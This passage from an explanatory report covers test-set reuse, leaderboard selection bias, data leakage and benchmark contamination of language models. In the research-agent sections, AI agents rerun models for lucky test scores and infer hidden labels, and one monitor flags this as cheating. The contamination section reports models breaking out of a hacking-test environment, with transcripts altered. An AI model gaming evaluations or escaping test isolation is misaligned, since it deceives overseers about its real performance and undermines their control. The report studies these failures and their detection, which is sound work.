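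Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how choosing by test score can mislead a careful analyst. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new records. They put half the records in a holdout set, their name for test data. The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, then checked each one against the holdout set. A variable passed if its correlations in the two sets had the same sign and were both larger than 0.01 in absolute value, which is one standard deviation for noise of this kind. The analyst then built a classifier that added up the votes of the 500 strongest variables that passed, and it scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

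A short calculation reproduces that number. A random variable's correlation with the label has a 32% chance of exceeding 0.01 in either direction in the training data, and a 16% chance of doing so in the same direction in the holdout data. About 5% of the variables therefore pass, or 500 of the 10,000. Their correlations with the holdout labels average about 0.015, which is too weak for any single variable to be useful. Adding 500 of them gives a signal of about 7.6 against random variation of √500, or 22.4, so the mean of the sum is 0.34 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable with that mean is positive 63% of the time.

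In the earlier simulation with 5,000 random predictors, the researcher selected predictors before dividing the data. Here the analyst divided the data first and checked every finding on records that had not produced it, which is usually good practice. The mistake was to use those records again for the final score. The analyst learned very little about the holdout set from each check, but the final classifier combined the results of thousands of checks.

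### A holdout set that limits its answers

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a holdout set safely. The analyst can work freely with the training data but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. These queries are for averages, such as the share of items that a model labels correctly.

For each question, Thresholdout calculates the average on both the training data and the holdout data. Suppose a model scores 85% on the training data and 84% on the holdout data, and the threshold is four points. The algorithm returns the training score, 85%, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the model had scored 70% on the holdout data, the algorithm would have returned 70% plus a small random number and deducted one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering. It also adds random noise to the threshold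 so the analyst can't work out exactly where it lies.

The method is based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any answer depends on a single record. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual holdout records and cannot adapt a model to them. This protection holds even when each question depends on earlier answers, although it gradually weakens as the analyst asks more.

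The formal guarantee has four quantities: a tolerance τ, an acceptable probability of failure β, the number of questions m and the budget B. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average in the population, as long as fewer than B of the questions concerned averages that the training data misstated by more than τ/2. The holdout set must be large enough, and the size it needs grows in proportion to

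ln(m/β)/τ² × min(B, √B),

ignoring a further logarithmic factor beside √B. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The budget can grow only a little more slowly than the square of that size.

These growth rates leave out constants, which are large. With the proof's constants, answering 1,000 questions with a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence would require about 70 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. In their experiment they used 10,000 holdout records and less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the variables were related to the label. But the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four points.

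The guarantee covers only reuse of the holdout. It assumes that the holdout records are independent draws from the population of interest, so the method would not detect the duplicate photographs or repeated bearings described earlier. Everyone who uses the data must also share the same budget, so someone has to keep a permanent count of how much has been used.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that most of the field still uses ordinary holdout sets. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a simpler precaution for a series of benchmark contests, which is to keep several test sets and use each one only as validation data after its round.

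### New photographs for old benchmarks

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of reuse had made two of the best-known benchmarks worthless, as it would have if the worst case were typical. The two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and obtained 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

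Some later papers cite these drops as proof that the field had overfitted its test sets. Recht and colleagues considered that explanation and thought it unlikely. They divided the difference between the error on the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here D and D′ are the populations of images that S and S′ were drawn from. The first part is the effect of adapting models to the old test set. The second arises if the new images are harder than the old ones, and the third is chance variation in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most.

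To separate the first two parts, Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. Later models were the product of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if adaptation had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. The results showed the opposite pattern. In percentages, the best straight-line fits were

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet.

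Both slopes are greater than 1, so a one-point gain on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method of a type that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models barely changed.

Recht and colleagues also had direct evidence that small differences between images matter. Like ImageNet's creators, they had paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. They built three versions of the new test set, all correctly labeled, that differed in how many workers had picked each photograph.

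| Average share of workers who picked the photograph | Average change in accuracy from the old images |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average share of 71%, so the first version was the closest match and supplied the main result. Recht and colleagues favoured a difference in difficulty as the explanation, because changing how they selected the photographs moved accuracy by 14 points with the same models. They could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's accuracy on new images by a similar amount, because that would leave the order and the slope intact. Testing for this would require new and old test items drawn at random from the same pool.

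### Thirty-five thousand submissions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has data of this kind. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants can submit predictions repeatedly and see their public scores, but the private scores determine the winner and stay hidden until the end. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

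*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by no more than two points on average, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of these had a split that was not properly random, and the other four had very little test data. For example, one had only 90 public test items, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

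The submissions with the highest public scores are the most likely to benefit from selection, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10%. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the largest deviations were about one point. One was in the direction that overfitting would produce, and another was in the opposite one.

The formula for the best of k scores makes this less surprising. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions, but its public test set had 249,344 items, so the standard error was at most 0.1 points. The best of that many equally good, independent submissions would score only about 0.4 points too high. In the worst case for adaptive reuse, the error would have been far larger, on the order of √(35,247/249,344) ≈ 0.38, or 38 points. The Kaggle results are strong evidence that entrants do not come close to this worst case, but weaker evidence about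 small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum size.

Kaggle entrants also had a reason to be careful, because they knew the hidden scores would decide the prize. Researchers who publish a score on a public benchmark may lack that incentive, since their model may never be scored on a second test set.

Several mechanisms may explain why ordinary reuse does so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly build on clear improvements, so they learn less from the test set than the number of tests implies. Recht and colleagues also suggest that standard training methods may produce too narrow a range of models for anyone to find one that fits the test set by accident. The convolutional networks (a common kind of image classifier) they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from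 test set reuse* adds that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000.

This evidence supports the ranking of models on large, long-established benchmarks. It gives much less support to a paper that tries 20 versions and claims a one-point improvement on 1,000 test items.

### Twenty-seven private variants

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each system. A score from a few thousand votes is noisy, so a company that can choose among several scores gains an advantage, even though there is no fixed set of test items to overfit.

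*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard's operator let some companies test several unnamed variants at once and publish the score of only one. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

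The paper's argument is the same as the one for the 20 classifiers. If each variant's estimated score includes some random error, then on average the highest score is greater than the score of any one variant chosen in advance. Singh and colleagues also simulated the size of the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

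Their experiment on the real leaderboard is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction, so chance could easily produce this 17-point difference, and choosing the highest score takes advantage of such differences. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score a little over 20 points too high. A second pair, two different versions of a larger model, scored 1059 and 1097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

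The operator first replied that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, stated that the bias from this selection "vanishes rapidly" as users cast fresh votes on the released model. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the operator promised to label the released model's score provisional until users had cast 2,000 votes after the release. It also said the paper contained factual errors and, as The Decoder reported, disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage.

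The operator is right that fresh votes solve the statistical problem, because they act as a new test set. But they solve it more slowly if the old votes still count. If a variant was chosen after 2,000 votes and those votes are kept, roughly half its lucky lead remains after another 2,000. The threshold is also generous, since the best of ten equal variants is expected to score about 1.5 standard errors too high by chance. Singh and colleagues asked for a stricter remedy, in which the operator would permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each company could test. Readers could then see all the runs from which the company chose.

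### Research agents that choose by score

An AI agent that can run experiments day and night can make far more attempts than a human team. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97.

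Wen and colleagues removed the test labels from the agents' working environment. The agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a separate service, which returned only a score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process. Agents also found ways to infer some hidden labels from the scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set.

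Limiting the number of submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents did the same things but used their submissions more carefully. Limits may also be weak because, as the table of expected maxima shows, cutting the number of equally good candidates from 100 to ten reduces the expected inflation only from 2.5 standard errors to 1.5.

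The score of 0.97 is therefore a poor estimate of how well the winning method would work elsewhere. Better evidence comes from two data sets that the agents had not used in this search, one on mathematics and one on programming. The best method beat the human baselines on both, and a second method beat them only on mathematics, so the agents' progress was not all luck. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on a larger production model, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

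Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) set up a stricter experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test items. One monitoring program checked each method's code before training, and another checked the agents' complete working records afterwards.

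The second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun the same model in case chance gave it a higher score. One agent described this in its notes as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues did not report any flagged method as a winner. Each rerun used approved code and was scored correctly. The monitor could identify the reruns as cheating because it had the history of attempts and the agents' stated reasons.

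Even without deliberate reruns, the top score would be biased. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each kind of behaviour, and the leaderboard put the highest score first. Chen and colleagues state that this score is biased upwards because it is the maximum of many noisy evaluations. On a single benchmark of about 200 items, the average size of theirs, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the highest score among 150 equally good, independent models would be about 7.5 points too high. The actual bias was probably smaller, since the methods differed in quality and each score combined three to five benchmarks. The bias also complicates the comparison with human researchers, whose 30 ideas gave them far fewer chances of a lucky score.

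Chen and colleagues were more careful with their remaining data, keeping one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. On all ten leaderboards, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selection did not bias this result because the hidden scores had played no part in the ranking. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. From that point they called it a validation set and used Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model invents new scenarios, for the final test.

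## How much do leakage and test-based selection inflate scores?

The faults described so far did very different amounts of damage. Rescaling customer records before the split left accuracy almost unchanged, while selecting predictors from pure noise cut the estimated error rate from 50% to 3%. Such cases cannot show which faults are worst in general, because they also differ in data, model and score. A paired experiment removes those other differences. The researcher takes one data set, one split and one model, runs the pipeline correctly, runs it again with a single deliberate fault, and subtracts:

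inflation = AUC of the faulty run − AUC of the correct run.

An easy data set raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. The inflation figures below are in AUC points, where one point is 0.01.

### Two sets of paired experiments

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran 28 experiments of this kind on up to 2,047 public data sets, plus a separate one on dated records. Each data set was a table with a yes-or-no label, and the median one had 1,901 rows and 18 features. Most experiments used logistic regression and random forests with five-fold cross-validation. Even with no fault, changing the seed typically moved a random forest's AUC by about 0.3 points, so Roth treats smaller differences as noise.

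*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used only eight data sets, two of them synthetic. Combining these with five faults, three kinds of model and five random splits gave 8 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 600 pairs. Pairs from the same data set are not independent, so Sharma averaged within each data set before calculating margins of error.

The table gives the average inflation in AUC points. A dash marks a fault that the study did not measure.

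| Fault | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling columns using all rows | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with the medians of all rows | – | −0.1 |
| Selecting features with all labels, few features per row | 0.1 | – |
| Selecting features with all labels, many features per row | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Copying test rows into the training data | 0.4 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Replacing categories with average labels from all rows | 2.1 | 2.4 |
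| Splitting dated records at random | 2.3 | – |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | 4.0 | – |
| Choosing the best of ten seeds by test score | 4.5 | – |

In both studies, steps that ignore the labels did little harm on data of this kind. Roth tried nine, including compressing the columns into fewer and grouping numbers into bins, and eight of them changed AUC by about 0.1 points or less. The ninth, a chain of three such steps, lowered AUC by 0.7 points, so the faulty pipeline looked slightly worse than the correct one.

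Sharma's eight data sets are too few to establish which of the three larger effects is worst. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.6 to 4.9 points for average labels, 0.6 to 3.4 for feature selection and 0.4 to 2.8 for duplicates.

### Choosing among configurations and seeds

The two largest averages come from choosing by test score, and both need careful interpretation. For the first, Roth built a pool of 19 configurations of three algorithms. The faulty procedure tested ten of them and kept the highest score, while the comparison picked one at random. The faulty procedure scored higher on 92% of the data sets. But a researcher who chose properly, on validation data, would also usually beat a random pick, so some of the four-point difference is a real improvement in the model.

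When the faulty procedure had only one configuration to choose from, both sides were picking at random, so the difference should have been zero, but it was −2.1 points. Roth attributes this to noise, but chance would almost never produce so consistent a gap over 2,047 data sets. The two sides probably also differed in how they measured AUC, in which case the four points may instead be an underestimate.

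For seeds, the selected run was compared with the average over ten runs, so none of the gain came from finding a better model. Picking a seed added 4.5 points in one experiment. In a second, also with ten seeds, it added 1.6 points for random forests and exactly zero for logistic regression, which reaches the same solution whatever the seed. The paper does not reconcile the two results. A safer conclusion is that picking a seed can add a point or more for a randomised method and nothing for a deterministic one. In the second experiment, going from ten seeds to 100 added one more point, consistent with the slow growth of the expected maximum.

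Roth also found that stopping training when the test score is at its best, a subtler kind of selection, added 0.8 points.

### More rows

Roth repeated four of the experiments on samples of different sizes. Oversampling here means duplicating rows from the smaller class before the split.

| Rows | Rescaling on all rows | Best configuration by test score | Best of ten seeds | Oversampling before the split |
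|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 24.7 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 | – |

Roth attributes the fall in the seeds column to the shrinking standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n, but the figures follow that rule only loosely. Inflation should have halved between 500 and 2,000 rows, but it hardly changed. At 5,000 rows it should have been about 3.7 points, but it was only 0.7. The data sets also changed between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, because 239 were large enough for the first three sizes and only 152 for the last two, so the drop may not be entirely due to the extra rows.

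The advantage from choosing a configuration is still 3.5 points at 100,000 rows. Roth attributes what remains to real differences between algorithms. The faulty pipeline chose among several algorithms and the comparison used only one, so on large data sets the gap mostly reflects a better algorithm. That gain is legitimate, and a researcher would also have made it using validation data.

Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90% of the gain on a data set of median size. This estimate measures chance by the larger seed result, 4.5 points. With the smaller result, 1.6 points, the share would be about a third.

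These results are consistent with Roelofs and colleagues' finding of little overfitting in Kaggle competitions. Five-fold cross-validation on the median-sized data set in Roth's study tests about 380 rows at a time, far fewer than in most of the Kaggle test sets.

### Models that memorise

Duplicated rows help a model only if it can memorise them. Roth copied test rows into the training data and ranked six algorithms by how much their scores rose. Naive Bayes gained least, because it summarises each feature separately for each class and has almost no way to store an individual row. The others, in increasing order of gain, were logistic regression, XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees), random forests, nearest neighbours and an unrestricted decision tree. Nearest neighbours gains because a copied test row becomes its own closest match. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*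 (Roth, 2026), a companion paper, gives a range of 0.4 to 2.4 points.

Sharma copied 20% of the test rows and found a similar pattern, with gains of 0.65 points for logistic regression, 1.35 for nearest neighbours and 2.55 for random forests. Duplicates therefore bias comparisons between flexible and simple models in favour of the flexible one. In Roth's experiments, the decision tree's extra gain over logistic regression rose from 1.1 points when 5% of rows were duplicated to 6.4 points at 30%.

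On 777 data sets with uneven classes, Roth found that oversampling before the split inflated scores by almost the same amount whether the researcher interpolated new rows with SMOTE or repeated existing ones. This supports Roy's view that interpolated customers inflated the scores on the telephone benchmark, since a changed mix of classes cannot explain a rise in AUC.

### Small categories

Target encoding replaces each category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the rows in it. If the researcher calculates these averages before the train-test split, a test row's encoded value includes its own label. To isolate this effect, Sharma added a column of random categories unrelated to the label, so any gain had to come from the leak.

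The number of rows in a category determines how much of the label leaks. With c rows in the category, the encoding of test row i is

(y_i + the sum of the other c − 1 labels) / c.

Changing y_i from 0 to 1 raises the encoding by 1/c. The other labels vary at random, and if the two classes are equally common they give the encoding a standard deviation of √(c − 1)/(2c). The leaked label therefore stands out from the random variation by a factor of

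(1/c) ÷ (√(c − 1)/(2c)) = 2/√(c − 1),

which is 2 for a category of two rows, 1 for five rows and 0.29 for fifty. Sharma's measurements for logistic regression fall in a similar way. The inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten, 0.84 with twenty and 0.61 with fifty.

A larger data set does not reduce the inflation from target encoding if each category still has few rows. The largest of the eight data sets, a survey about extramarital affairs with 6,366 rows, had the most inflation, at 9.8 points. Without it, the average would be 1.4 points instead of 2.4. The effect was close to zero on a data set about wine, where the correct pipeline already scored 0.997, leaving almost no room for a higher score.

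### Features per row

Roth found that the average inflation from feature selection was only 0.1 points on 72 data sets with fewer features than rows, while Sharma found an average of 1.9 points. The results differ because Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to every data set and then kept the 25 columns most closely related to the label. Inflation averaged 1.8 points on Roth's data sets with more than one feature for every ten rows, and it reached ten points on some with about as many features as rows.

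Sharma's results for individual data sets fit this explanation. Iris, a collection of flower measurements, has 150 rows and only four real features, so at least 21 of the 25 selected columns were noise that happened to match the labels, and the inflation was 4.9 points. The survey about affairs also gained 150 noise columns, but with 6,366 rows few of them could match the labels by chance, and the inflation was 0.35 points. A breast cancer data set showed no inflation. It has 30 real features, most of which could presumably match the labels better than the noise columns and fill the 25 places.

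When a dataset has thousands of features and few patients, selecting features with the test patients' labels can greatly inflate the score. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) tested whether blood measurements could identify Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.998 when 50 measurements were selected using every patient's label, and 0.711 when they were selected using only the training patients (95% interval for the difference: 0.10 to 0.48). Selecting measurements by how much they varied, without using the labels, caused no inflation.

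Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found the same with brain scans. They measured the connections between 268 brain regions, which gives 35,778 features per person, and kept 5% of them. In a study of about 600 young people, selecting features on everyone's data raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.01 to 0.48 for attention problems, from 0.30 to 0.47 for a reasoning test, and from 0.80 to 0.83 for age. The gain was largest for attention problems because the model had no real pattern to use. The effect was smallest in a study of nearly 8,000 children.

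Rosenblatt and colleagues also describe a 2017 paper, since retracted, on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Its model had no predictive power once other researchers removed this fault.

### Dated records

Random cross-validation cannot reveal a mismatch in time, because the correct and faulty runs both mix old and new records. Roth therefore trained on earlier rows and tested on later ones. The early rounds then had less training data, which also lowers the score, so Roth compared the results with a shuffled version that used training sets of the same sizes.

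On 14 data sets with genuine dates, scores were 2.3 points higher on average with the random order. On 92 series of currency prices, where Roth expected no usable pattern over time, the difference was −0.6 points. The 2.3-point average depends heavily on one data set about credit card fraud. The inflation there was 12 points on a sample of 20,000 rows but 1.3 points on all 284,000. If the average includes the 12-point figure, using 1.3 instead would lower the average to about 1.5 points.

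Studies of single problems show how much the effect varies. *Breath-Dx* (2026) screened for disease with electronic noses, sensors that respond to chemicals in breath. AUC fell by 5 to 12 points when the test data came from a later period. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) predicted ad clicks and found that a random split scored 1.4 points higher than a test on a single day. Across four test days the difference ranged from −0.4 to 1.6 points, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the starting date.

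The way data is split can also change which model scores best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models on records from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Switching from a random to a chronological split reversed the ranking of the two model families. Under the random split, every model had similar training and test scores, which researchers often take as a sign that a model will work on new data.

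### When steps that ignore the labels matter

The near-zero results for rescaling and similar steps are averages over particular data sets, so they don't show that such steps are always safe. Responding to advice from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman on screening features before the split, Moscovich and Rosset (2019) proved in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that these steps can bias an estimate upward or downward.

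One of their examples has C equally common categories. The researcher merges every category with fewer than two rows into a group called "rare", for which the model predicts zero, the overall average. If the researcher does this before leave-one-out validation with n training rows, the held-out row counts towards its own category. That category is then rare only if no training row belongs to it, which has a probability of about e^(−n/C). A new row does not count towards its category, so the category is rare if it appears at most once in the data, which has a probability of about (1 + n/C)e^(−n/C).

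If the labels have no noise, all of the model's error comes from rare categories. With as many rows as categories, the two probabilities are 0.37 and 0.74, so the validation error is half the true error, even though the merging step uses no labels.

Leakage can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, keeping the columns with the highest variance across all rows favours columns in which the held-out row has an extreme value, and extreme values are harder to predict from. For a simplified version of this procedure, Moscovich and Rosset proved that the bias disappears as the number of rows grows, but increases without limit if the number of columns grows and the number of rows does not. The bias should therefore be small for Roth's median data set, which has about 100 rows for every column, but it could be large for many medical data sets, which have fewer rows per column.

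In real brain imaging data, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that removing the influence of background variables from all participants at once lowered r, by 0.09 for the reasoning test. Correcting for differences between scanning sites on all the data made almost no difference. But *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that using a test site's unlabelled scans to correct that site's data added 3.1 AUC points for a random forest and nothing for a neural network. The leak-free version left the test site uncorrected, so the leak itself added at most 3.1 points.

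In small studies, the effect of leakage can also vary widely around its average. Rosenblatt and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 children and allowed members of the same family to appear in both the training and test data. The change in r for the reasoning test ranged from −0.34 to 0.25, compared with −0.12 to 0.13 in samples of 400.

### Size and visibility

Fitting a scaler before the split changes the score on ordinary tabular data by less than a new random seed does. Textbooks warn against this error, and a reviewer can spot it in a single line of code. Choosing the best of ten seeds can add several points on a small data set, but a reviewer cannot detect it from the winning run alone.

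Feature selection and target encoding before the split are also visible in the code, but they can account for anywhere from none of the score to almost all of it. To estimate the inflation, a reviewer needs to know whether the step used the labels, how many features there were per row, and how many rows were in each category.

The benchmarks also don't cover the fault that can matter most, a feature that gives away the answer. Ubaida and colleagues audited a pipeline for detecting autism that reported a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the diagnosis) of 0.999. They found five faults, although they write that "no step felt like a shortcut in isolation", and corrected them in stages. Two of the data sets were questionnaires in which the label was whether the sum of ten answers reached a fixed number, and removing them cut the score to 0.637. The next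 stage removed predictions that the pipeline had generated from the labels and stopped it from choosing model versions by test score, which lowered the score by another 8 percentage points. After all the corrections, and a change in which model they reported, the score was 0.632.

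## How does a benchmark get into a language model's training data, and who can tell?

Most of the faults described so far happened inside the project that reported the score, but contamination usually happens earlier and in another organisation. Suppose a university team tests a language model on 1,000 public exam questions, grades the answers with correct code and reports 82%. Two years before, the model's developer had crawled the web for training text and picked up a page where a student had posted 300 of the questions with their answers. The team has made no mistake, and if the crawler had missed that page, nothing in the team's files would be different except perhaps the score.

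This makes contamination the least local of these errors. A reviewer could read all the team's code and every run it made without learning about the page, because the only record of it is in the developer's training data. By contrast, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an entirely local error, in which a widely used scoring program gave a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. Anyone can find such a bug by running the program on the right answers.

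### Five routes and the safeguards they get past

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping the test items secret, the obvious precaution, closes only one of five routes to contamination. They order the routes so that each bypasses the safeguard that stops the one before it.

| Route | What reaches the model | Safeguard it gets past | What stops it |
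|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | – | Withholding the items, or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Withholding the items | Tracing sources, or writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Tracing sources | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
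| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Writing new items after training ended | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Every precaution about training data | Isolating the model and reading its logs |

The direct route includes verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations of benchmark items, since withholding the items would have prevented all three. It also includes leaks through fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of questions and answers. Other models now write many of these questions, and a benchmark item can get in as the template for a synthetic one. Training on reworded items can still raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, matched GPT-4's benchmark scores after training on rephrased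 test items.

A private benchmark can be contaminated from the start. If a team bases its questions on published case reports of genetic diseases, a model may have already trained on those reports. A question might also ask which gene probably causes a disease, given the evidence up to a certain year, when the model has trained on the later paper that identified the gene. Searching the training data for copies of the test questions would miss both problems, because neither involves a copy.

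The distributional route is the most debatable, because it resembles a student preparing for an exam with past papers, which few people would call cheating. Angulo and colleagues reply that the score then measures familiarity with a template instead of the reasoning the benchmark is meant to measure. They suggest that evaluators choose a set of harmless changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and report the score with and without them.

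A model can also acquire the answers during a particular test run. A coding task may come with the project's version history, which contains the fix. A model with web access may find the benchmark and its answers online. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. A benchmark's creators cannot rule this out for later users, but the people who run the test can often check, because the model's logs record searches and file accesses. Logs are weaker evidence after a break-out. In the July case, someone or something had altered the transcripts, according to the investigation that Angulo and colleagues cite.

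Few published scores come with this information. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders and an adjudicator examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% fully described a control against direct contamination, and none covered all five routes. The coders often disagreed about whether the acquired route applied to a document at all, so the figures for that route are rough.

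### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for the test items. The usual method splits each item into overlapping sequences of, say, 13 words, indexes them, and flags any training document that contains at least one. Shorter sequences catch more partial copies but also more coincidental matches. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, describes a version with five-word sequences that gives more weight to rare ones and takes into account overlap with both the question and the answer.

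Word matching can miss a training text that restates a test item in different words. To find such texts, a program can convert every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the training texts whose embeddings are closest to each test item's. Someone then has to judge the retrieved texts, since two puzzles about trains may have similar embeddings but need different solutions. *IronLLM* counts a retrieved fine-tuning example as contaminated only if it also tests the same thing as the benchmark item.

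Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, applied this method to Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a random 1% of the pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item however different their wording. They then had another language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

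The Olmo team had already filtered its data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All of the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The MBPP figure needs careful interpretation. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such functions. The measure is also sensitive to small errors, because an item counts if any one of its candidates does. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs at random, 63% of items would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should reduce such errors. They also searched only a small sample of the pretraining data, which could make the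 figure too low.

Their search also found exact copies of benchmark items in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for right answers. The data contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores, and it corrected the data after learning of the copies. Outsiders could find the copies only because the team had published its training data.

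### Testing the model for traces

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, but they can look for signs that a model has memorised a benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test based on the order of a benchmark's items, which is usually arbitrary. The evaluator gives the model the whole benchmark in its published order and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each word given the words before it. The evaluator then repeats the calculation for many shuffled orders and compares the results.

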